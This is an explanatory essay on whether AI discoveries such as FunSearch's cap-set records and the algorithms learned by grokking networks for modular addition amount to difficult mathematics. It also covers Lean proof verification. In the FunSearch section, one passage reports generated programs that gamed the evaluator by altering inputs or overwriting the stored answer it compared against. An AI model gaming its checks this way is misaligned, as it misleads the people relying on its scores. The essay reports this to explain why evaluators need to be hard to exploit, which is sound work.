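# How far search-based AI discoveries are from the mathematics that humans find difficult

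## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Score-guided search is a way of finding mathematical objects by computer. One program produces many candidates, a second program (the evaluator) scores them, and the best ones are used to produce the next round. In December 2023 Google DeepMind, working with the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, announced FunSearch, a system of this kind in which a language model writes the candidates. It had found a set of 512 vectors with a property that mathematicians had studied for decades, while the largest such set previously known had 496. The team published the result in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Headlines such as Scientific American's *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem* followed, and people began to ask whether AI would soon outperform humans at research mathematics.

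Research on how small neural networks learn modular addition raised the same question. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks first memorised their examples and only much later began to answer unseen ones correctly, a change that researchers call grokking. Neel Nanda and others looked inside such networks and found that they transformed the numbers using complicated mathematics that nobody had programmed in (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

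### Two readings of the early results

Some people had reason to take these results as early signs of mathematical ability. Nobody had known of a 512-vector set, so the model could not have recalled one from its training text. FunSearch also returned short programs that a mathematician could read, and Ellenberg said he learned something from studying them. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), who helped make the system, called the result "just the beginning" and expected the method to improve as language models did.

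Sceptics accepted FunSearch's record but disputed what it showed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, pointed out that nobody told the language model which problem it was working on. Millions of times, it received two short functions and a request for a similar third, while the surrounding program directed the search. Davis wrote that even an AI with superhuman mathematical powers would have no opportunity to use them in that role. He concluded that the success indicated nothing about the model's knowledge of mathematics, and he ranked FunSearch among the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to the subject. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, added that people had to write new code for each problem.

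Much of this disagreement is about when a right answer is evidence of understanding the mathematics behind it. Ellenberg gave an example in his 2024 conference slides, *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*. A whole number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. A network that has learned only that multiples of 4, 9 and 25 are not squarefree will classify about 97 of every 100 whole numbers correctly. A few more rules of the same sort will bring it closer to 100, but it still won't have learned the general idea. Ellenberg's summary was "Accuracy of answers near 100%, proportion of concept learned is 0%." This is a good reason not to infer ability directly from a score. It doesn't show that high scores always require so little understanding, and Ellenberg thought the FunSearch programs were much richer than a list of such rules.

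By December 2026, it was clear that AI could do research mathematics. AI systems had solved several famous open problems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had certified a proof of that 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. These later proofs came from different methods than the 2023 results, so what the 2023 results were evidence for is a separate question.

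### Examples, proofs and bounds

The vectors in the FunSearch record are strings of eight entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Adding two vectors means adding their entries position by position and keeping each remainder after division by 3. A cap set is a set of such vectors in which no three distinct ones add to zero. Three distinct vectors add to zero exactly when, in each position, their entries are all the same or all different. The card game Set uses the four-entry version. Its 81 cards have four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that, on each feature, all match or all differ.

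A layout of 20 cards containing no such triple is a construction, an explicit object whose properties anyone can check directly. It proves that the largest cap set in four dimensions has at least 20 members, so 20 is a lower bound, but it doesn't rule out a cap set of 21. Ruling that out requires an argument that covers every possible layout of 21 cards. Mathematicians have such an argument, so 20 is also an upper bound, and the largest cap set in four dimensions has exactly 20 members.

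When Davis wrote in January 2024, nobody knew the exact maximum for any dimension above six. FunSearch's 512 is a lower bound for eight dimensions. As Fawzi said in the story that Scientific American carried, "We don't prove that we cannot improve over that". To check the 512 vectors, a computer takes each of the 130,816 pairs, works out the one vector that would complete a zero sum, and looks for it in the set. Ruling out a set of 513 by checking the possible sets one at a time would take far more work, because the number of sets is about 780 digits long.

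A construction proves only statements that one example can settle, such as the statement that a cap set of a given size exists. Other statements cover infinitely many cases, such as the statement that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. A billion failed attempts to find such a fraction would not prove that none exists. The usual proof starts by assuming that there is a fraction in lowest terms whose square is 2. Its top and bottom would then both have to be even, which contradicts the assumption that it is in lowest terms. A single example can only disprove a statement about all cases, as 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime.

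Ellenberg remarks, however, that "even a single large example can narrow the gap" in what mathematicians know about all dimensions. Joining every vector of a cap set in *m* dimensions to every vector of a cap set in *n* dimensions gives a cap set in *m* + *n* dimensions, so the sizes multiply. The four-dimensional 20-card layout therefore gives a cap set of 400 in eight dimensions, 8,000 in twelve, and so on, a growth factor of at least 20^(1/4), or about 2.11, for each added dimension. But extending the example to higher dimensions relies on a theorem, the multiplication rule, and gives only lower bounds on the largest possible size.

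Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. IAIFI, a research institute that helped build a public version of FunSearch, compares this to sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes seconds but filling it in may take an hour. It also argues that in many areas of mathematics, finding the right example is harder than proving a theorem about it. That deserves some weight against the sceptics, since finding examples is what FunSearch did. Following a proof is likewise usually far easier than discovering one, and a computer can now check proofs.

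### Language models, reinforcement learning and Lean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters start out random, and training adjusts them over a vast amount of text so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) argues that this task is less shallow than it sounds, because predicting the next symbol halfway through a proof in algebraic geometry with near certainty requires knowing some geometry. After this initial training, developers train the model further so that it can hold a conversation, write working code or attempt a proof.

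Reinforcement learning is a kind of further training in which a model attempts a task, a program rewards successful attempts, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make such attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can often check the answer without a human judge. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned in this way to spend more time on a problem and to re-evaluate its first approach. Developers have used such training to produce reasoning models, which are language models that work through many steps before they answer. FunSearch instead used an existing model without changing it and improved a pool of programs from round to round. Because reinforcement learning changes the model itself, what the model learns from one problem can help with the next.

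*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the programming language and proof checker that mathematicians use most often for this. The author, human or machine, writes a statement in code and then a proof of it. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules. The proof may cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales. Lean also provides a reward for reinforcement learning where none existed before. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, but *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) points out that a proof checker can reliably check each step.

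Lean doesn't guarantee that a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives the example of a Lean statement that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. The statement compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

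That slip is harmless, because the kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement *easier* than intended is worse, since the kernel may accept a proof and people may think the intended theorem has been proved. The formal statement can also differ from the paper's theorem without anyone having made a slip. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with accompanying Lean code, and by Xena's count the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had never claimed that it did). So people still have to read the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had written and read a formal statement before any proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that statement, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.

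### What "difficult" can mean

Mathematicians call problems difficult for several reasons, and a problem can be difficult in one way and not in another.

People sometimes call a problem difficult because it has stayed open for a long time although many have tried it. Research mathematics is slow, and Williamson notes that it is not unusual to work on one problem, on and off, for decades. But age alone is a weak guide to difficulty, because a question can last for decades partly because few people are working on it. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised an optimisation method, and for 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles on the best value. Ernest Ryu proved it in 2025, after some days of trading partial arguments with ChatGPT. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he said that it was not the most important problem, though he knew ten people who would be glad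 of a solution.

A problem may instead need an idea that is not yet in the literature, so that reading widely and recombining known techniques will not be enough. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) uses as its standard the chemist August Kekulé, whose daydream of a snake eating its own tail led him to see that benzene is a ring. As of June 2025, it reported no language model doing anything comparable. This kind of difficulty is hard to measure, because nearly every new argument reuses old parts and experts can disagree about how much of it is new.

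Developing a new theory takes more than finding a new idea. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but Andrew Wiles's proof draws on a theory of elliptic curves and modular forms that took number theorists much of the twentieth century to build. Ju and Dong write that score-guided systems find specific objects and "do not explicitly engage with the formulation of conceptual frameworks". A program can score a set of vectors by counting them, but it's much less clear how a program would score a definition.

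Some results remain hard to understand after they have been proved. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map by reducing the question to thousands of cases that a computer checked. The mathematician William Thurston, whom Williamson quotes, thought the controversy that followed came from a continuing desire for "human understanding" of the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is now a much larger example. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide to a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, and the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove in classical terms. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a mathematician who believes a theorem because Lean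 accepts it is basically appealing to authority until they have studied the argument.

AI can therefore be close to difficult mathematics on one of these measures and far from it on another. FunSearch made a small advance on a decades-old question without any new theory, and it produced a program that people could read. A machine-checked proof can settle a famous conjecture before anyone can explain why it is true. The distance in human understanding could grow if proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them.

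## How did FunSearch find larger cap sets, and what did the language model contribute?

FunSearch's language model wrote short functions that rank vectors, and an ordinary computer program turned each ranking into a cap set. To find out how much the model contributed to the 512-vector record, the FunSearch team and others have removed or replaced one part of the system at a time.

### Cap sets in two dimensions

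There are only nine vectors with two entries, and they fit on a three-by-three grid. Twelve triples add to zero: the three rows, the three columns and six diagonals, four of which wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians call these triples lines, so a cap set is a set of points that contains no complete line. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of size 4.

A cap set here cannot have five points. It can have at most two points in each row, so five points would have to be split 2, 2 and 1. Besides its own row, three lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and together they cover the other two rows. The four remaining points all lie on those three lines, so two of them must be on the same line. Together with the lone point, they make three points on a line, which a cap set cannot contain.

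The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points and about 7.2 million lines. Combining the largest cap sets in six and two dimensions gives a cap set of 112 × 4 = 448 points. Mathematicians had reached 496 points by combining smaller cap sets in a more complicated way.

### How the search works

People wrote two parts of the system for the cap set problem, an evaluator and a skeleton. The evaluator takes a set of vectors, checks that it contains no line and returns its size. The skeleton builds the set greedily. It scores every vector with a priority function, sorts the vectors from highest score to lowest, and adds each one in turn unless it would complete a line with two vectors already in the set. Only the priority function changes during the search.

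The skeleton skips any vector that would complete a line, so every priority function that runs produces a valid cap set, though a bad function produces a small one. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians. They expect it to be most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where the model's code can be imprecise because a strict procedure enforces the constraints.

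The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every vector, so all the vectors tie and the skeleton takes them in dictionary order. In two dimensions it adds 00 and 01, skips 02 because those three sum to zero, adds 10 and 11, and skips the rest. In any dimension it keeps exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s. It skips every vector containing a 2 because changing the 2s to 0s gives one vector already added, changing them to 1s gives another, and the three sum to zero. This gives 2ⁿ vectors, which is the best possible for *n* = 2 but poor for *n* = 8. The table compares these sizes with the results in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

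| Dimension | Constant priority | Best known before | FunSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 128 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 256 | 496 | 512 |

To get from 256 to 512, the system repeats one cycle many times. It draws two functions from its pool and puts them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one as version 0 and the other as version 1. It then adds the header of an empty version 2, with a comment describing it as an improved version of version 1. The language model writes four bodies for version 2 for each prompt. The system runs every new function, discards those that crash or exceed time or memory limits, and stores the rest with their scores. The model was Codey, a Google model with extra training on code. The team chose a fast model over a slower, better one and used about a million samples.

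This kind of search needs a way to move from one candidate program to a similar one, but it is hard to define what makes two programs similar. Williamson points out that a language model avoids this problem because it can produce new programs similar to the few it is given.

The pool is divided into ten separate populations, or islands, because a single population can fill up with variants of one mediocre idea that small changes may not improve. Every four hours the system empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island.

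Within an island, the system strongly favours high-scoring functions. It groups functions with the same score, and the chance of drawing a group with score *s* is proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* starts at 0.1 and falls before resetting. If the score is the size of a cap set in a given dimension, one extra vector makes a group at least 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. Much of the variety therefore has to come from keeping several islands. Among functions with equal scores, the system favours shorter ones.

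### What the 512-vector program looks like

The winning function fits on a page. It scores each vector based on where its zeros are and whether three pairs of entries match: the second and last, the third and second-last, and the fourth and third-last.

The team then listed the 512 vectors in the order in which the skeleton had added them, and noticed a pattern that would have been much harder to see in a shuffled list. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. Those first 128 are half of the 256 vectors without zeros in eight dimensions, and the function's code suggested that they were the ones in which at least two of the three mirrored pairs match. With some further analysis, the team wrote a direct description of the whole set as four blocks of 128. This construction closely resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible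 cap set in six dimensions, which has 112 vectors and dates from the 1970s.

### The growth rate, and a symmetry in the code

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension than about its size in any one dimension. The 512-vector set does not by itself improve the lower bound on that growth rate. Under the multiplication rule, it gives a growth factor of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181 per dimension, which is less than the 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, already given by the Hill cap. The best proved upper bound is about 2.755.

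The better lower bounds come from a cleverer way of combining small cap sets. Mathematicians start with three of these sets, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a list of patterns. The pattern 002 joins a vector from set 0, a second vector from set 0 and a vector from set 2 end to end. Each pattern produces a family of long vectors, and the aim is to choose many patterns whose families together still contain no line.

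An admissible set is a list of patterns that guarantees this. In the version that FunSearch used, all the patterns have the same number of nonzero symbols, and no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three patterns must also have a position where their symbols are 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2, in some order. Vectors drawn from the ingredient sets in those combinations never sum to zero, so one such position is enough to prevent a line. The patterns 002, 020 and 200 form a small admissible set.

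An admissible set is full-size if it has one pattern for every choice of nonzero positions. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had raised the lower bound on the growth rate to 2.2180 with a full-size set of 11-symbol patterns, each with 7 nonzero symbols. He used a SAT solver, a general program for logical constraints, and added restrictions he had worked out by hand. FunSearch found a full-size set of 792 patterns, each with 12 symbols, 7 of them nonzero, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The FunSearch team also ran 1,024 copies of a SAT solver in parallel on the 12-symbol case, each for at least 50 hours, and all of them failed, even with Tyrrell's restrictions.

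The larger improvement came after people read the code. The team first reran the search from the successful function, with a small penalty for each high-priority pattern that the skeleton had to reject. They hoped that a tighter description of the set would also be easier to understand. The new function was longer but more regular. It treated positions with the same remainder after division by 4 alike, and it compared only symbols four or eight places apart. The 12 positions therefore formed four groups of three, and rotating the symbols within a group left the priority unchanged.

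The greedy procedure could have broken this symmetry by skipping some patterns, but the team checked and found that the set was symmetric too. They guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. Each group of three positions then needs one of seven codes, so a 24-symbol pattern becomes a string of eight codes. That leaves about 5.8 million strings to consider instead of 282 billion patterns.

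The restricted search found a full-size set for 15 symbols with 10 nonzero, which gave a lower bound of 2.2194. It then found 237,984 of a possible 346,104 patterns for 24 symbols with 17 nonzero, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The team called this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years.

FunSearch's improvement of 0.0022 was still small. Tyrrell had calculated that the same six-dimensional ingredients could not raise the bound above about 2.233, even with an unlimited supply of admissible sets, and he did not expect a significant gain from finding more of them by computer. FunSearch closed about a seventh of the gap between the previous bound and that limit. In 2025, Zhai, Wei and colleagues used a related method in *X-evolve* to search 27-symbol patterns and reached 2.2203.

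A different method has since raised the bound much further. Naslund announced a construction that gives 2.22175, and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, then proved a bound above 2.2292. Earlier constructions required every small building block to be free of lines. Lu allows blocks that contain lines and proves that the way they fit together keeps lines out of the finished set, with a computer checking a finite number of cases. Lu's improvement over FunSearch's bound is about four times FunSearch's improvement over the previous one, so a new way of combining blocks raised the bound considerably more than a better search within the old way.

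### Bin packing, success rates and costs

FunSearch also worked on online bin packing, a practical problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin before it sees the next. A common rule, best fit, chooses the bin with the least room that can still hold the item. Starting from best fit, FunSearch found rules that use the tightest bin only when almost no space would be left over, which avoids gaps too small for any later item. In a test with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. On a standard benchmark with 120 items per problem, the advantage was much smaller, 5.30% compared with 5.81%.

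FunSearch's success rate varied widely between problems. Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512. For admissible sets, 3 of 5 runs completed the 12-symbol set and 2 of 5 completed the 15-symbol set. But all 15 runs across the three sizes improved on Tyrrell's bound. All 10 bin-packing runs beat the usual rules.

The team estimated that one admissible-set experiment, with two million samples, would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware. They gave no estimate for the cap set runs, but at the same price per run, 140 of them would cost $112,000 to $196,000. That is a lot for one set of vectors, though a well-funded research group could afford it.

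### What the language model contributed

Davis's claim that nobody told the model what problem it was working on is slightly too strong. The sample prompt in the team's paper begins with "Finds large cap sets", and a comment on the first function mentions the cap set again. But the prompt contained no definition, evaluator, skeleton or numerical scores, so the model had very little to reason from. The team published no tests with those comments removed, so it's unclear whether they helped.

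The team tested FunSearch with parts removed, using the 15-symbol admissible set, which has 3,003 patterns when complete. Without evolution, the model received only the starting prompt repeatedly, and the results were far worse. Results were also far worse without the skeleton, when the model had to write code that produced the whole ordered list of patterns. With a single island, the runs found large sets but never a complete one. When the model was shown one earlier function instead of two, one run in five succeeded, compared with two in five for the full system. The model's first guesses were therefore far from enough, and it needed the structure that people had built around it.

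The team then kept that structure but replaced the language model with random edits from a hand-written list: insert an arithmetic operation, delete one, or change one of its inputs. They adjusted the list so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. This version made more progress than they expected, but after more than 50 million programs, no run had come closer than 240 patterns to the complete set.

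Davis obtained exact figures for the best FunSearch run from Pawan Kumar, a member of the team:

| Calls to the language model | Patterns missing from the complete set |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The first 840 calls closed about 60% of the gap, but about 95% of the calls went to the last 75 patterns. The version with random edits needed more than a million programs to come within 800. Davis himself called FunSearch's early speed astonishing.

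These results support part of Davis's critique. Evolution and a good skeleton can make progress without a language model, so progress alone is not evidence of mathematical understanding. But the model made the search far more efficient and meant that people did not have to design edits for each problem. The most natural explanation is that it had learned from human code which changes to a program are likely to be sensible. This is real knowledge of programming, but the results can be explained without assuming that the model knew much about cap sets.

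There is only weak evidence that stronger models did better, as they should have if mathematical knowledge had been important. StarCoder, an open model, did somewhat worse than Codey. None of its five runs completed the 15-symbol set, though it also found sets that improved on the old bound. Ellenberg and colleagues later tried seven newer models on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, with eight runs each. Two of the cheapest models, at less than a dollar a run, found the largest sets, of size 448. GPT-4o cost $20 a run and reached 397. None found a set of size 512, even though the record program had been public long enough to be in some models' training data.

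Paying more for a model brought little improvement, but this doesn't show that the newer models were worse than Codey. Each run was far shorter than the original ones, and even at the original success rate there would be about a one-in-five chance that all 56 would miss. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which used FunSearch on a problem in algebra, also reports no visible improvement from larger models, in experiments that cost about $10 in total.

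One explanation, from Davis, is that the design gives a model no way to use greater mathematical ability. Zhai and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They also found that the choice of model made little difference, although their prompts described the problem. Adding a hint that the score depends on relations between neighbouring and mirrored entries helped greatly. Information about the mathematics could therefore improve the search, but in this case people supplied it.

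The FunSearch team claimed little more for the model than Davis did. They wrote that it probably used little context about the problem, and described it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". Alex Novikov, a member of the team, later told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), for *AI Finds A Way*, that the models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and that the creativity came from "hill climbing in the code space". He had not expected it to work so well.

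Novikov also recalled programs that raised their scores by cheating. Some altered their inputs or returned the wrong type of number, and one overwrote the stored answer the evaluator used for comparison. The search favors any program that scores well, so it needs an evaluator that is hard to exploit.

*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical analysis, describes FunSearch as enumerative search: it generates candidates and tests whether they beat the old record. This description is accurate but omits how much the scores and the model's tendency to write plausible code narrowed the search.

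Davis was also surprised that the team had used such a simple skeleton. The priority function ranks every vector in advance, without taking into account which ones are already in the set. Ellenberg and colleagues also found this "very strange", and compared it to a chess engine that ranks all possible moves before the game and then always plays the highest-ranked legal one. On another problem, choosing points on a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle, they tried functions that took the current set into account, but these did worse than fixed rankings. The original team had likewise gained nothing from letting cap set programs use the current set in a more sophisticated way. Davis's other suggestions, such as a search that can go back and swap vectors, remain reasonable, but the simple skeleton limited the search less than it appears to.

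The reason such crude rankings work is still not well understood. The team's explanation is that large cap sets are highly structured, so short programs can describe them, and the search favours short programs. The symmetric admissible sets are some evidence for this. Fewer than 1% of the full-size 12-symbol sets have the symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found one with the symmetry.

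Davis thought a bias towards short code was plausible but objected to the team's comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Given unlimited time, a program of about 40 lines could find the exact maximum in any dimension by trying every possibility. Shortness therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the programs must also finish in a reasonable time. Novikov said that nobody had known beforehand whether the best cap sets had short descriptions.

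The team's strongest argument for the method is that people can learn from its programs. Omar Fawzi (2026), in the slides *FunSearch: Program Search Using LLMs*, calls this "actionable" interpretability. The symmetry is the clearest example, because people found it by reading code and it led directly to better bounds. Davis considered this exchange between people and programs the most interesting part of the project. He jokingly gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit, although the paper describes the discovery as the team's, but he was right about how the work was divided. The search produced a function with a regularity, and people noticed it, proved that symmetric sets could be built from smaller pieces, and decided to look for larger ones.

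Davis doubted that anyone could predict whether such an exchange would happen again. The isosceles problem gave a modest second example. Nearly all the functions that FunSearch found for it favoured points near the edge of the grid. Ellenberg and colleagues then worked out that this was because points that are far apart are less likely to form an isosceles triangle. They call this obvious in hindsight but say they had not thought of it before they saw the results. However, every machine-learning method they had tried on the problem produced the same pattern, so they did not need readable code to notice it.

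## What does a network discover when it learns modular addition?

FunSearch produced programs short enough for people to read. When a network learns modular addition, however, its method is encoded in numerical parameters, more than 200,000 in the best-studied case. Researchers had to analyze the network's internal workings to find out what it had learned.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the late learning that made these networks interesting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on part of a table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, then tested whether they could fill in the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers.

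In the most dramatic run, the network trained on half of the division table and answered nearly all of those examples correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to become nearly perfect. More training data shortened the delay. With weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other adjustments. It did not generalise on some operations. On *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even with 95% of the table.

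### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs quickly but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

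The network learned to place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is 113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The frequency is how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* go round the circle. The network then adds the angles for *a* and *b* using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. A full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, so the network doesn't have to take the remainder in a separate step. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

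With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, the method adds 216° and 288° to get 504°, which is the same direction as 144°.

| Candidate | Its angle | Distance from 144° | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0° | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 144° | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 216° | 72° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 288° | 144° | −0.809 |

The correct answer, 2, has the highest score by a wide margin. With 113 numbers on the circle, however, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so the right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than the best wrong one. A small error anywhere in the network could put the wrong answer ahead. Choosing a different *k* doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the numbers in the same 113 positions in a different order, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

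But the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ between frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from all the others. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.59.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly as *p* increases. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of *p* is enough to give the right answer a comfortable lead. By their formula, four frequencies picked at random for *p* = 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by 0.4. They also found that networks could work with one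 frequency but rarely used so few.

### How researchers confirmed the algorithm

A network's parameters can contain waves that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation to see how its performance changed, a test called ablation. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer with simple trigonometric formulas, each using a single frequency, and accuracy did not change.

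This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about the inside of a network, because the network still worked when the formulas replaced parts of it. The match is not exact, though, as a weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's output.

The team also used the key frequencies to look back over the training run. At each stage, they measured how well the network did using only those frequencies, and how badly it did on its training examples without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised examples and did not use the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, even for examples it had already memorised, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. From then until about pass 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network had therefore developed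 its method gradually, well before that jump. However, the team could take these measurements only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network produced a different algorithm. The method described above, which they called the Clock, has to multiply quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*. They thought a transformer does this with attention, the part that varies how much the network draws on each input. When they held attention constant, the network still learned addition perfectly, but its scores had a pattern that the Clock could not explain.

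The second method, called the Pizza, averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies on the line through the centre and 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. Both pairs add to 6. The midpoint of 8 and 10 is on the same line, on the other side of the centre, and their sum, 18, also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12. Every remainder has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which its ordinary layers can easily compute.

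Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has trouble with pairs of opposite numbers. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, but both midpoints fall at the centre, where all the lines cross. Zhong and colleagues used *p* = 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. Other frequencies help because they arrange the numbers differently, so pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When the team kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

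These descriptions fit only some of the networks. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, about 34% had arranged the numbers in clean circles. The share was 12% or less for transformers with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' methods for later study.

Researchers now dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared 703 trained models and found nearly identical structure in the two kinds of transformer. They also examined a network that Zhong's team had published as an example of the Clock, and its first layer showed the same filled disc of midpoints as the Pizza. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

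If they are right, networks don't use the familiar method and normally use the one that was new to researchers. The ablation results would still stand, since both methods combine several frequencies and favour the same answer, and the disagreement is about the step in between.

McCracken and colleagues describe the variants' shared method as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group.

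### Why training produces waves

One explanation for the waves is that the solutions with the largest margin use them. The margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's in the worst case. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that, in a simple network with enough neurons, every solution with the largest possible margin has a single frequency in each neuron. The proof doesn't explain how training reaches such a solution.

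He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed how the network learns this solution. Each neuron starts with a small random amount of every frequency. The frequency with the best combination of initial size and alignment between layers grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron. Each neuron's signal is still noisy, but the errors differ between neurons and cancel when the network adds the signals up. In their main experiment, with *p* = 23, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

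That analysis assumes that waves are the right way to describe the parameters. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data. If *a* is 3, the answer is always *b* shifted by 3, so the addition table is a collection of shifts. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so when the parameters are small, the equations for training split into nearly separate equations, one for each frequency.

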